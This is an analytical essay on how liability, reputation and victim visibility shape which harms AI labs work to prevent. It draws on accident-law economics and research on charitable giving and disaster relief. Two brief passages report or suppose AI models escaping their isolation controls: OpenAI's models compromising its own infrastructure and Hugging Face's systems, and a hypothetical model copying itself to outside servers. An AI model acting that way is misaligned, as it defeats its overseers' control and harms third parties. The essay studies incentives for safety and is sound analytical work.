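# Whose harms shape AI lab safety priorities and how that bias could be measured

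## How a company decides which harms to prevent

AI labs, the companies that build large artificial intelligence models, spend part of their money, staff time and computing power on preventing harm. No lab can study every harm its models might cause, so each has to choose which ones to study. That choice determines whom the safety work protects, and there is an economic reason to suspect that labs favor people whose injuries cost them money.

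Two $1 million losses involving the same lab's models could cost the lab very different amounts. In the first case, a business pays for the lab's coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, and the agent wipes the business's records. The business knows which product did the damage. It has a contract, and it can demand compensation, sue or move to a competitor. In the second case, scammers use one of the lab's models to imitate the voices of relatives in trouble, and 25 people lose $40,000 each. None of them ever dealt with the lab, and hardly any could find out whose model made the voice. The lab can expect to pay for a good part of the business's loss and almost none of the 25 people's losses.

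The $40,000 is close to the average loss in real complaints. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses totaling $893 million.

### What safety work consists of

A lab's safety work starts with research, much of it on alignment, which means making a model behave as its makers intend and keeping it responsive to human oversight. The lab then tests the model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as attackers and try to make the model cause harm. The lab uses the results to shape its safeguards, which include training the model to refuse certain requests, adding filters and limiting who may use it. Once the model is in use, the lab monitors it for problems, and when something goes wrong, staff investigate,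 contain the damage and report it.

These stages overlap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that published safety policies commonly set a timetable for testing during training, before release and after it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate controls for research, for use inside the company and for public release. It is hard to tell how much harm these measures prevent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of such practices and finds that evidence of their real-world effect remains limited.

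Preventing harms takes computing power and time as well as money for salaries. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) put the overhead of a new monitoring system at roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The company had also stopped part of its training for two weeks while it hardened its research environments.

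### Who bears the harm

An AI model can harm the company itself, its customers and users, or bystanders who neither bought nor used the product. Economists call a bystander's harm an externality when the company does not pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the same distinction between customers and third parties. A consumer who acts on a model's faulty advice suffers a product harm, while a writer whose copyrighted text the model reproduces suffers a bystander harm.

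One event can harm both a model's developer and bystanders. During internal tests in 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data sets.

Identifying who bears a harm leaves three things to establish: how thinly the harm is spread, how much power the victims have and how visible they are. A dispersed harm affects many people, each of whom loses too little to act on it or cannot trace the loss to its source. A marginalized group has little power to complain, sue or be heard because of its members' income, language, race, location or legal status. A salient victim is an identifiable person who attracts public attention. A dispersed harm is not always a harm to the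 poor, though these categories are easy to confuse.

The scam figures show that it need not be. A loss of $40,000 is hardly small; what makes it dispersed is that the victim cannot trace it to a lab. And the victims mostly had savings to lose. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, or about 71 percent. In internet crime of every kind, people aged 60 and over reported losses of $7.7 billion in 2025 against $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties, and older Americans do not lack a voice: the organization that publicized those numbers, AARP, is their own lobby. (The figures cover only people who complained. Victims who speak little English or avoid the police may well be missing from them, so a heavy toll on the poor could exist alongside this one.)

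*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of biased software that courts use to assess defendants' risk before trial. This software harms the accused, who did not buy it. An accused person often has little power, but the harm is not dispersed, because it falls on one identifiable person in a documented case. Customers can also belong to a marginalized group. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that is rare in its training data. A paying user who speaks that language presumably has weaker protection than one who writes in English. Hugging Face, by contrast, was a well-known bystander with technical staff and had no trouble being heard.

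### The standard model of care

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who make the final decision are also responsible for revenue and release dates. As a first approximation, it is therefore reasonable to treat the decision as a firm weighing the cost of safeguards against other costs.

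Economists have a standard model for this, which Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out. Let x be what an injurer spends on care, counting effort as well as money, and let p(x) be the chance of an accident that does harm H. Spending lowers the chance. An earlier and longer survey under the same title, by Shavell (2005), adds that p is convex, so that each further dollar buys less safety than the one before. Society does best when x minimizes

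x + p(x)·H,

the cost of care plus the harm still to be expected. An injurer who must pay for all the harm it causes faces exactly this sum and picks the same x. Brown proved this in 1973, both for strict liability, where the injurer always pays, and for negligence, where it pays only if its care fell below the standard that a court sets.

The proof assumes that damages equal the harm. Suppose instead that the company expects to bear only a fraction of the harm's cost, its internalized share, written φ. It then picks x to minimize

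x + φ·p(x)·H.

φ is the share of a harm's cost that the company bears through damages, fines, lost sales and damage to its reputation. If courts would hold the company liable with probability q and the harm otherwise costs it nothing, φ equals q. The share also falls when a company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages in full.

For customers, φ can be high even without courts. If buyers knew a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for a risky one, and by Shavell's reasoning the seller would then take proper care without any liability. Buyers seldom know that much, but bystanders lack even this influence because they have no price to negotiate with the seller.

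Part of the cost of a harm can also reach a lab through its business customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. When the model misbehaves, the firms bear all the reputational losses and penalties. The provider still invests in safety, because the firms bargain over the access fee and will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, because the fee returns only part of the value its investment creates. The result concerns everyday errors, not catastrophes, and it depends on the errors hurting the firms, which otherwise have no reason to pay to prevent them.

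To see how much φ matters, suppose H is $1,000 million and p(x) = 0.1·e^(−x), with x in millions of dollars. With no spending, the chance of harm is 10 percent, and each additional million cuts the remaining chance by about 63 percent. The company minimizes x + 100φ·e^(−x). An extra dollar of care saves it 100φ·e^(−x) dollars of expected cost, so it spends until that saving falls to one dollar, at x = ln(100φ).

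| Internalized share φ | Spending on care | Chance of harm left | Expected harm left | Part the company expects to bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.6 million | 0.1% | $1 million | $1 million |
| 0.1 | $2.3 million | 1% | $10 million | $1 million |
| 0.01 | nothing | 10% | $100 million | $1 million |

As φ falls, spending on care falls slowly and expected harm rises fast. A company that bears a tenth of the cost of harm instead of all of it spends $2.3 million less on care and leaves $9 million more in expected harm, nearly all of which falls on other people. At φ = 0.01, even the first dollar of care saves the company no more than a dollar, so it spends nothing. The last column shows that the company expects to bear $1 million in every row, so a manager who looks only at the company's own exposure would think all three risks were equally well managed.

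That equality comes from the exponential formula, and nobody knows the true curve for any AI harm. Tsoy, for instance, assumes that accident costs fall as a power of the amount of safety training data. But on any curve where spending lowers the risk, a lower φ never leads to more care.

### Unequal weight and unequal spending

A company is biased, as the term is used here, when it gives different weights to equal harms, for example by counting an injury to a bystander for less than the same injury to a customer. "Equal" must mean equally severe as injuries. If harms were measured by lost earnings, the same injury would count for less when the victim was poor, even before the company made any decision.

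A lab can spend unequally on different harms without being biased. With the curve above, a lab that gives full weight to every harm spends $4.6 million against a harm of $1 billion and $2.3 million against a harm of $100 million. It would also spend different amounts on two equal harms if one were already unlikely or cheaper to prevent.

A company can also undervalue harm to bystanders and still spend as much on prevention as a company that gives harm full weight. Suppose one lab gives full weight to a $100 million harm to its customers, and another gives a tenth of full weight to a $1 billion harm to bystanders. Both spend $2.3 million. The difference between them is in the revealed weight, the value that a company's spending implies for one unit of harm to a given group. Estimating it requires data on the size of the harm and the effectiveness of prevention.

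In the basic model, the weight is φ because the company considers only its own costs. Real weights can be higher because founders and staff may also want to prevent harms the company will never have to pay for, a motive the model leaves out.

### How a harm comes to count for little

A company can give a harm little weight because it does not pay for the harm, does not notice it or does not know how large it is.

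φ describes the case in which a company does not pay for the harm it causes, which economists expected in AI early on. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* predicted in 2019 that companies would under-invest in preventing harms that fall on third parties, spread widely or reach future generations, who cannot penalize anyone. Bengio and colleagues say much the same about harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Small losses also go uncompensated because suing costs too much. In Shavell's example, care costing a hundredth of the harm would prevent it for certain, but a suit costs more than the harm, so no victim sues and the injurer takes no care.

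Tracing a harm to its causes is harder still when AI agents act on their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a case in which an agent places a harmful order forty times before anyone checks. The vendor's web page, the retrieval system that accepted the page, the model that followed it, the permission to place orders and the slow review all contributed. Without a record of how each step led to the next, a court could not divide the damages among the companies involved.

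A harm that the people who set priorities never hear about gets no budget, however much it would have cost the company. Which harms they hear about depends largely on who can report them. OpenAI can learn of incidents through automated monitoring, employees or feedback from end users, according to *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a summary of the company's procedures by the trade outlet Blockport. The woman who wired her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice is neither an employee nor an end user. She may still write to the company, if she can work out which company to write to, but her case would arrive through one of the listed channels only if the monitoring caught the scammer.

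A lab may also look for a harm and misjudge it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a lab that relied on the benchmarks would have missed the problem.

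Underestimating a harm can look just like indifference to it. A lab that expects to bear the whole cost of a $1 billion harm, but estimates that cost at $100 million, spends $2.3 million on preventing it. A lab that knows the true figure but expects to bear only a tenth of it spends the same amount. Better measurement would double the first lab's budget but wouldn't change the second's.

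## The view that labs prevent the harms they would have to pay for

A lab may spend too little on preventing a harm because it misjudges the harm or because the harm falls on other people. On the economic view, the second reason explains most of what labs neglect. Labs would protect customers because customers pay them, and protect bystanders only as far as courts, regulators or bad publicity would make harming them expensive for the lab. This could happen even if all of a lab's managers were decent people, because each answers for a budget that leaves out most harm to bystanders.

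The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) classes the weak incentive to prevent diffuse, delayed or hard-to-trace harms as a market failure. Its example is a system that lets people make intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't included in the cost of developing the product. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Victims also can't count on the courts when several companies share responsibility for a harm.

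According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developers need stronger incentives and more accountability before they will adopt the best practices. This fits the economic view, since a company that knows how to prevent a harm but doesn't has presumably decided that prevention isn't worth the expense. But haste or poor management would explain it equally well. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing who was harmed in each incident and what the incident cost the company.

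### Accidents to customers and accidents to outsiders

Trout divides accidents by victim and by size, with examples from AI in each cell.

| | The victim is a customer | The victim is a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer acts on a model's faulty advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted material |
| Over $100 million, rare and sudden | A coding agent puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

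Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes, a conclusion that suits the employer. According to Trout, the company did not fund the research. The classification draws on standard accident law and does not depend on the case for insurance. It covers only accidents and excludes deliberate misuse, which injurers cannot insure, so it has no cell for the voice-cloning scam. The reasoning about third parties still applies to the scam's victims, who, like the copyright owner, had no dealings with the lab.

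When the victim is a customer, prices can partly replace lawsuits as a deterrent, because informed buyers pay less for a risky product. If buyers expect $50 of harm, the seller gains by removing the danger whenever that costs less than $50. If buyers can't judge the danger in advance, concern for its reputation may still make the seller careful, because a seller that hurts its customers loses their later business. The studies that Trout reviews find that reputation often brings care closer to the efficient level, but that it works less well as competitors multiply or their products become more alike, presumably because each seller then has less future profit to protect.

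Labs have a commercial reason to stop their models from hallucinating, which means presenting invented claims as fact. This unreliability keeps banks from using the models for core business, and a lab that solved the problem would win a large market. Trout concludes that much safety work is hard to separate from ordinary product improvement, and that fierce competition should lead labs to fund a good deal of it.

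Reputation protects customers because they can stop buying from a lab that harms them, but a copyright owner or the victim of a cyberattack has no purchase to withhold. When a lab harms such bystanders, it loses sales only if its customers choose to punish it on their behalf, so liability has to supply most of the incentive to prevent these harms. In the simplest models it can, and competition does no damage as long as companies pay for the harm they cause. But Trout finds that competition can push care too low when safety research has high upfront costs and rivals can copy the results, or when other research promises a better return. Rare catastrophes fit this description well, because preventing one brings no visible improvement that a lab could sell, and a manager who holds a post for a few years will probably have left before it happens.

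Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question listed biased decisions among its examples, the total stayed the same but fewer researchers chose "much more". Trout takes this as evidence that labs neglect catastrophic risks in particular. But the survey recorded opinions, not budgets. Biased decisions often hurt outsiders with little power, so the same answers could mean that researchers themselves give those victims less weight.

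Even for customers, the argument from price assumes that buyers can see what they are paying for. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) considers an expert, such as a doctor, who buys a recommendation from an AI system before choosing between a safe and a risky treatment. The system is reliable with probability ρ and otherwise recommends at random, so its recommendation is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The developer can spend money to raise ρ, but the doctor can't observe how much it has spent. She pays for the accuracy she expects, so a developer that spent less than she expected would collect the same price. In this model, only liability gives the developer a reason to invest.

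In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, the doctor has a reputation to lose but the developer does not. This assumption is severe, because a lab that sells to the same hospitals every year also has a reputation to lose. Public benchmarks also give real buyers some information about quality, although the errors of the models trained to sound warm did not show up on them.

A seller can restore some of the incentive by voluntarily accepting liability. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright suits over material that its AI software generates. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit the company to investing more in avoiding infringement. The customer's contract also passes a bystander's loss back to the seller. This helps publishers, who can sue the customer, but not people who cannot find out which product caused their loss.

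### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A victim can win in court and still collect little, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, works out what this does to care. Let A be the company's assets. In the earlier notation, the company now minimizes

x + p(x)·min(A, H).

If H is smaller than A, the company would pay for the whole harm, so it takes proper care. Once H exceeds A, the company minimizes x + p(x)·A, which doesn't depend on H, so any further harm costs it nothing. It spends until the last dollar of care saves it a dollar of expected payments, where −p′(x)·A = 1. The socially optimal level of care is higher, where −p′(x)·H = 1. The internalized share φ is then A/H, which falls as the harm grows.

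Shavell gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person expects to pay only $1,000. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is therefore worth $100 to the injurer and $1,000 to the victims. The person will also take up the activity too readily, since a gain of $5,000 exceeds the expected payment but is only half the expected harm. A lab makes the equivalent mistake when it releases a model that it should have held back, even if it releases the model carefully.

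Under the accident curve used earlier, a lab with $20 billion in assets would spend $7.6 million to prevent a $20 billion harm, which is the right amount, but it would spend the same to prevent a $200 billion harm. Another $2.3 million would cut the expected harm in the second case from $10 million to $1 million, but the lab would gain too little to justify the expense.

Shavell treats care as effort, like attention while driving, which leaves the injurer's assets untouched. Labs mostly pay for care with money, and *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) shows that this can reverse Shavell's result that injurers who can't pay for all the harm they cause take too little care. Suppose a company has assets A, spends x on care, and would lose everything it has left in an accident, which happens with probability p(x). The company then minimizes x + p(x)·(A − x). *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained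 Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) explains that a dollar spent on care is a dollar that victims can no longer collect. This saves the company p(x) dollars on average, so the dollar of care costs it only 1 − p(x) dollars. For some levels of wealth, this discount is big enough to make the company spend more than the efficient amount.

The discount is too small to matter for catastrophes. If the chance of an accident is 1 percent, a dollar of care still costs 99 cents. For a company with $1 billion in assets that faces a larger harm on the same curve, Beard's correction changes spending of $4.6 million by less than $4,000. Dari-Mattiacci and DeGeest (2003) add in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* that overspending can arise only when care makes an accident less likely. The discount therefore does not cause overspending on care that only limits the damage, such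 as a faster way to shut down a runaway agent.

Whether the leading labs are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. Trout tested them against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid. Many startups would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because their assets were mostly software, reputation and staff, but investors might have rescued them. Trout used 2025 finances, and both companies have grown a great deal since. Trout came to think that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main problem, which contradicted Trout's earlier papers.

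That conclusion holds for a $20 billion harm, a figure based on insurers' capacity rather than on how much harm AI might do. Large firms can also arrange their corporate structure to shield assets from claims, as Miceli and Segerson note. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, pointed out that developers could earn trillions from AI that can automate the whole economy, but nobody could make them pay if it caused human extinction. The participant called this "privatized profits but socialized harms". The developers would also die, but on this reasoning they would take only their own deaths into account.

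Evans and Gilpatric, whose work Trout reviews, observe that owners also lose future profits when a company fails, so its current assets understate what they stand to lose. A company may take more than efficient care if the main threat to it is a ruinous lawsuit, but it takes even less care than the judgment-proof model implies if the main threat is weak sales. Trout considers weak sales the main threat to the AI startups, since they run at large losses and depend on investors who expect rapid growth.

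### A lab and its business customers

Many people use a lab's model through another company's product. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency uses a chatbot to deal with customers, and the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice to someone who asks about canceling a booking. The agency bears the cost, and the lab, as provider of the model, feels it only through its fee. Tsoy analyzes this as a game with four moves:

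1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game backward from the last move.

At the third move, each firm has a target level of safety and makes up any shortfall left by the provider's training. More investment by the provider may therefore save the firms money without making their products safer, until the provider's training alone exceeds the target.

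Each firm aims for more safety data than is best for the industry as a whole. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its competitors. It counts those sales as a gain, but they are mostly losses to the other firms. Under Tsoy's formulas, if five firms sell products halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, a fall in one firm's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry. If accident costs also halve whenever the amount of safety data doubles, each firm aims for about 50 percent more data than would maximize their joint profit.

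The provider has the opposite incentive, to invest too little, because it has already paid for its training when the bargaining starts. Under a flat subscription with equal bargaining power, the fee gives the provider half of its customers' benefit, so it stops investing once another dollar brings them less than two dollars of benefit. A fee that rises with use gives it even less. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each of them bargains alone. Tsoy says only that the provider *may* underinvest, because competition also makes the firms value safety more highly than the industry's profit would justify, and the fee passes some of that extra value to the provider.

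In an extension of the model with fees that rise with use, moving liability from an agency to the provider doesn't change safety investment. Suppose that accidents cost the agency $100,000 a year, and a new law moves $60,000 of this to the provider. The provider recovers the $60,000 by charging more, so profits and safety investment stay the same. Liability for costs that neither company had borne before does change investment. It raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If training can't, the new liability mainly makes the product less profitable, and investment may fall.

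The result about moving liability holds only if the firms know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a fee. De Chiara and colleagues assume that users cannot know this, and in their model who is liable matters a great deal. Real business customers probably fall between these two cases. A large bank can test a model itself, but a small travel agency is unlikely to.

Besides leaving out catastrophes, Tsoy assumes that the firms are all alike and that none can use the model to drive out the rest. A more important limit for the question of whose harm counts is that only costs that reach a firm affect anyone's decisions. The harm to the 25 scam victims would not affect any company's profits, so firms that invest "too much" by the standard of industry profit could still leave them unprotected. In an appendix, Tsoy adds harm to consumers that no fine covers, which changes the level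 of safety that would be best for society but not what the companies do.

### What the view predicts

If labs prevent the harms they would have to pay for, then among harms that are equally large and cost the same to prevent, they would work hardest on those that affect business customers with contracts. Consumers would come next, since they can leave but cannot easily judge a model's quality. Publishers and large companies would get some protection even when they are not customers, because they can sue. People who cannot trace their losses to a lab would come last, whether they are rich or poor. A retired executive who loses $40,000 to a voice-cloning scam would get no more protection than a night cleaner who loses the same amount, unless the executive is better able to identify the lab and make it pay.

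Delay should also matter. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), developers scope their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, and the harms they defer most are those that emerge slowly and are hard to attribute. The paper's examples include emotional dependence on a chatbot and the loss of skills. These harms fall on users, so being a customer is not enough to raise φ if nobody can connect the injury to the product. The paper's evidence is indirect, because its figures describe businesses in general and not the leading labs. Fewer than half of organizations, and 9 percent of small firms, actively monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, drift and misuse.

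The view predicts that a lab's spending to prevent a harm stops rising once the damages would bankrupt the lab. It would do no more to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster than one just big enough to bankrupt it, unless the same precautions happen to serve both.

The strongest test of this view is whether a lab works more on a harm after a court ruling or new law starts making the lab pay for it, even if the harm is no larger or better known than before. If a law only moves an existing cost from business customers to the lab, the lab's fees should change more than its efforts to prevent the harm. Sustained spending on a harm that no customer, court or regulator could make the lab pay for would be evidence against the view.

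### Reputation, staff and mission

The objection to this view is that it wrongly assumes AI companies care only about their own costs. The industry has publicly acknowledged that advanced AI could contribute to chemical, biological and nuclear disasters. Labs do appear to spend money on preventing them, and some of the people who do this work chose it for that reason.

Reputation is the weakest part of the objection, because φ already includes it. A lab that prevents a harm to avoid a scandal is protecting its own income. But if defenders of the economic view infer a large reputational cost whenever a lab is careful, no evidence could ever count against their view. They have to estimate that cost beforehand, for example from the sales that companies lost after earlier scandals. Reputation also gives labs less reason to prevent disasters than one might expect. Trout argues that an AI accident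 on the scale of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident, would damage every lab's standing. Each lab would then bear only part of the reputational cost of its own carelessness.

Staff have power over a lab because much of its value is in what they know, and California does not enforce noncompete clauses, so they can leave for a competitor. Trout gives the example of OpenAI in 2023, when the board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The threat worked, but the employees made it to bring back an executive, not to protect bystanders. How staff use their power depends on what they want, and they may own shares, which would give them a financial interest in the lab's success.

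A sense of mission can also make a lab either more or less cautious. Several heads of labs have said that AI could destroy civilization, and Trout believes they are sincere. But if they also believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will decide humanity's future, they have a moral reason to hurry as well as a commercial one.

Concern for other people can still change the result considerably. Suppose that a company gives harm an additional weight α simply because its leaders or staff want to prevent it. It then minimizes

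x + (φ + α)·p(x)·H.

With the earlier $1 billion harm and φ at 0.01, a purely self-interested lab spends nothing. If α is 0.09, meaning the lab values a stranger's dollar at nine cents, it spends $2.3 million and cuts the expected harm from $100 million to $10 million. Modest goodwill has the most effect where legal and market pressure is weakest, which makes the objection stronger than it first appears.

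An observer who knows only the $2.3 million cannot tell how much of the 0.1 weight comes from φ and how much from α. OpenAI's two-week halt in training is similarly ambiguous. Its models had compromised its own systems as well as Hugging Face's, so a company with no concern for outsiders might have stopped too. Separating the motives requires cases where the harm to outsiders is large and the cost to the lab is close to zero. Even then, α may not be a single number, because people who care about strangers do not care about all of them equally.

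## The view that visibility and social standing decide whose harm counts

Two explanations often appear together for why a lab's staff would care more about some outsiders than about others. The first is that labs act on the harms that get their attention, which are those whose victims they can picture. The second is that the usual definition of AI safety excludes some people's injuries, however well researchers have documented them. These explanations suggest different remedies. A newspaper photograph of a victim might help if the problem is attention, but if the problem is the definition, the harm would still go to a department that has no power to stop a release.

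Small differences in the weight a lab gives to a harm matter a good deal. On the accident curve used earlier, halving that weight doubles the expected harm that remains, as long as the lab still spends something on prevention.

### Identified and statistical victims

In 1987 the American public sent more than $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas. The thousands of children who die in car accidents attract no comparable donations. Psychologists call this greater readiness to help a specific person the identifiable victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested it with real money in *Sympathy and callousness*.

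The experimenters paid 121 people sitting alone in a university student center in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in a survey about technology. Each person received the money in one-dollar bills, along with a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave only figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for people who read the figures.

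Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Their donations to Rokia fell to $1.36, while donations to the statistical victims hardly moved, at $1.26, so the lesson made giving more consistent only by making people less generous to Rokia. A later experiment with 159 people got much the same result without a lesson. Rokia's picture alone brought in $2.38 and the figures alone $1.14, but a letter with both brought in only $1.43. Careful thought had a similar effect in another experiment, where people who had just done arithmetic gave less to Rokia than people who had just answered questions about their feelings, and neither task changed what people gave to the statistical victims.

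Visibility can help someone who has no power. Rokia was poor and foreign and could not demand anything from a student in Pennsylvania, yet she received more than twice as much as the statistical victims.

Small and colleagues suspect that low social standing works differently from low visibility. People often feel little immediate sympathy for victims of another country, race or class, so reflection might make them more generous. Small and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2002), who asked participants which AIDS patients deserved subsidized drugs. When the researchers overloaded participants' attention, both liberals and conservatives gave less to patients they blamed for being infected. With full attention, liberals treated these patients the same as others, but conservatives did not. If labs resemble these participants, a rushed safety team would be harder on people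 with low standing than a team with time to think.

### How strong the effect is

Later research found that the identifiable victim effect is weak overall. In *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), a meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means identification explained about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in help. The effect was reliable mainly for single victims, or in studies with features such as a photographed child, poverty, a victim who bore little blame and a request for money, nearly all of which were present in Rokia's letter.

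Maier and colleagues (2024) retested the claim of Small and colleagues and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that the effect explained zero percent of the variation in donations, with an upper confidence limit of 0.3 percent. The estimate from the first Pennsylvania experiment was 6 percent. Maier and colleagues did not copy every detail of the original, so differences in method might explain part of the gap. But *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that a review by Bekkers and colleagues found failures in field experiments too. The review did support one related technique. Donors give more when a charity first asks what they would give to help one person, and only then how many people they want to help.

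The number of victims may matter more than whether they are identifiable. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that larger groups of victims receive less help, which puts victims of dispersed harms at a disadvantage.

This evidence does not justify basing a theory of lab behavior on the effect of a photograph. The claim about attention could still be true, because every donor in these experiments had just read about a need, whereas a lab may never hear of most of the harms it could prevent. Better evidence for the claim comes from cases in which the people in charge heard about some harms and not others.

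### How other news affects disaster relief

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and its victims got no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, a storm of nearly the same size had struck India when there was less competing news. The networks covered that one, the US ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, and relief followed.

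Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, asked whether this pattern held across 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They could not simply compare covered and uncovered disasters, because worse disasters attract both coverage and aid, and officials may alert journalists to disasters they already intend to help with. An earlier study by Drury, Olson and Van Belle, described in Marginal Revolution's *What determines foreign aid after a disaster?* (2005), linked each *New York Times* story about a disaster to more than half a million dollars in extra relief. That study had the same problem, because it controlled for the disaster's magnitude, but no such control captures everything that makes a disaster serious.

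Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for something that changes the coverage of a disaster without changing how much help its victims need. They used two measures:

- whether the Olympic Games were on in the days after the disaster;
- "news pressure", the number of minutes that the evening news gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

Olympic events in Barcelona do not affect how much damage an earthquake does in Peru. Storms and busy news periods are both seasonal, so the analysis also adjusted for month and year, as well as for country and type of disaster. Neither measure was related to the number of people killed or affected, as one would expect if they reflected attention and not severity.

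The networks covered about 10 percent of the disasters, and about 20 percent of all the disasters received relief. When the top three stories took up an extra 2.4 minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. Eisensee and Strömberg calculate that a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief, and that one in the busiest news period needed six times as many as one in the quietest.

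Big news stories might have distracted officials from disasters, in which case coverage of the disasters itself would not matter. The researchers tested this by leaving out the one-third of each year's disasters that had the most competing news. The pattern remained among the rest, and a slow news week seems unlikely to make an ambassador more generous unless coverage matters. They also left out four politically charged Summer Olympics, and relief still fell during the other Games.

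Coverage made a difference for only some disasters. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have brought relief with or without television, and many small disasters would have received none either way. Among disasters just newsworthy enough to be reported in a quiet news week, coverage raised the chance of relief by roughly 68 percentage points, though with a standard error of 25 points. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points.

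News coverage is also biased. For the same expected coverage, a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe. Social standing can therefore affect attention, since where victims live influences whether the news covers a disaster, and coverage influences whether relief is sent. Ten times as many deaths raised the chances of coverage and relief by about 10 percentage points each. Ten times as many people affected raised the chance of relief by about the same amount, but the chance of coverage by only 3 points. If officials rely on the news to learn about harms, those that hurt many people without killing them are therefore at a particular disadvantage.

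### From donors and officials to companies

A lab's managers work with budgets, written criteria and committees, unlike a student deciding whether to donate five dollars. Those conditions resemble the ones under which the donors in Pennsylvania lost their preference for Rokia. If the comparison holds, labs should be less swayed by a single identified victim than the public is, but the experiments give no evidence that the same procedures would make managers care more about statistical victims.

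The disaster study is closer to a company's situation, but it does not establish why coverage brought relief. Eisensee and Strömberg suggest that viewers may lobby their representatives, politicians may want good publicity, officials may take coverage as a sign that the public cares, or the broadcast itself may make people care more. A company might respond to publicity for any of these reasons. But if it responds because it fears losing customers or provoking a new law, φ in the payment view already includes that fear. The attention view adds something only if a lab does more for a visible victim than the likely loss of sales and the legal risk would justify.

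The size of the decision matters too. For most of the period, a disaster declaration let an ambassador spend up to $25,000 immediately, and larger sums were settled later. A lab can change a filter or publish a new warning nearly as easily, but it can't retrain a large model in two days. If companies behave like the relief office, publicity should affect small, borderline decisions most and the main research program least.

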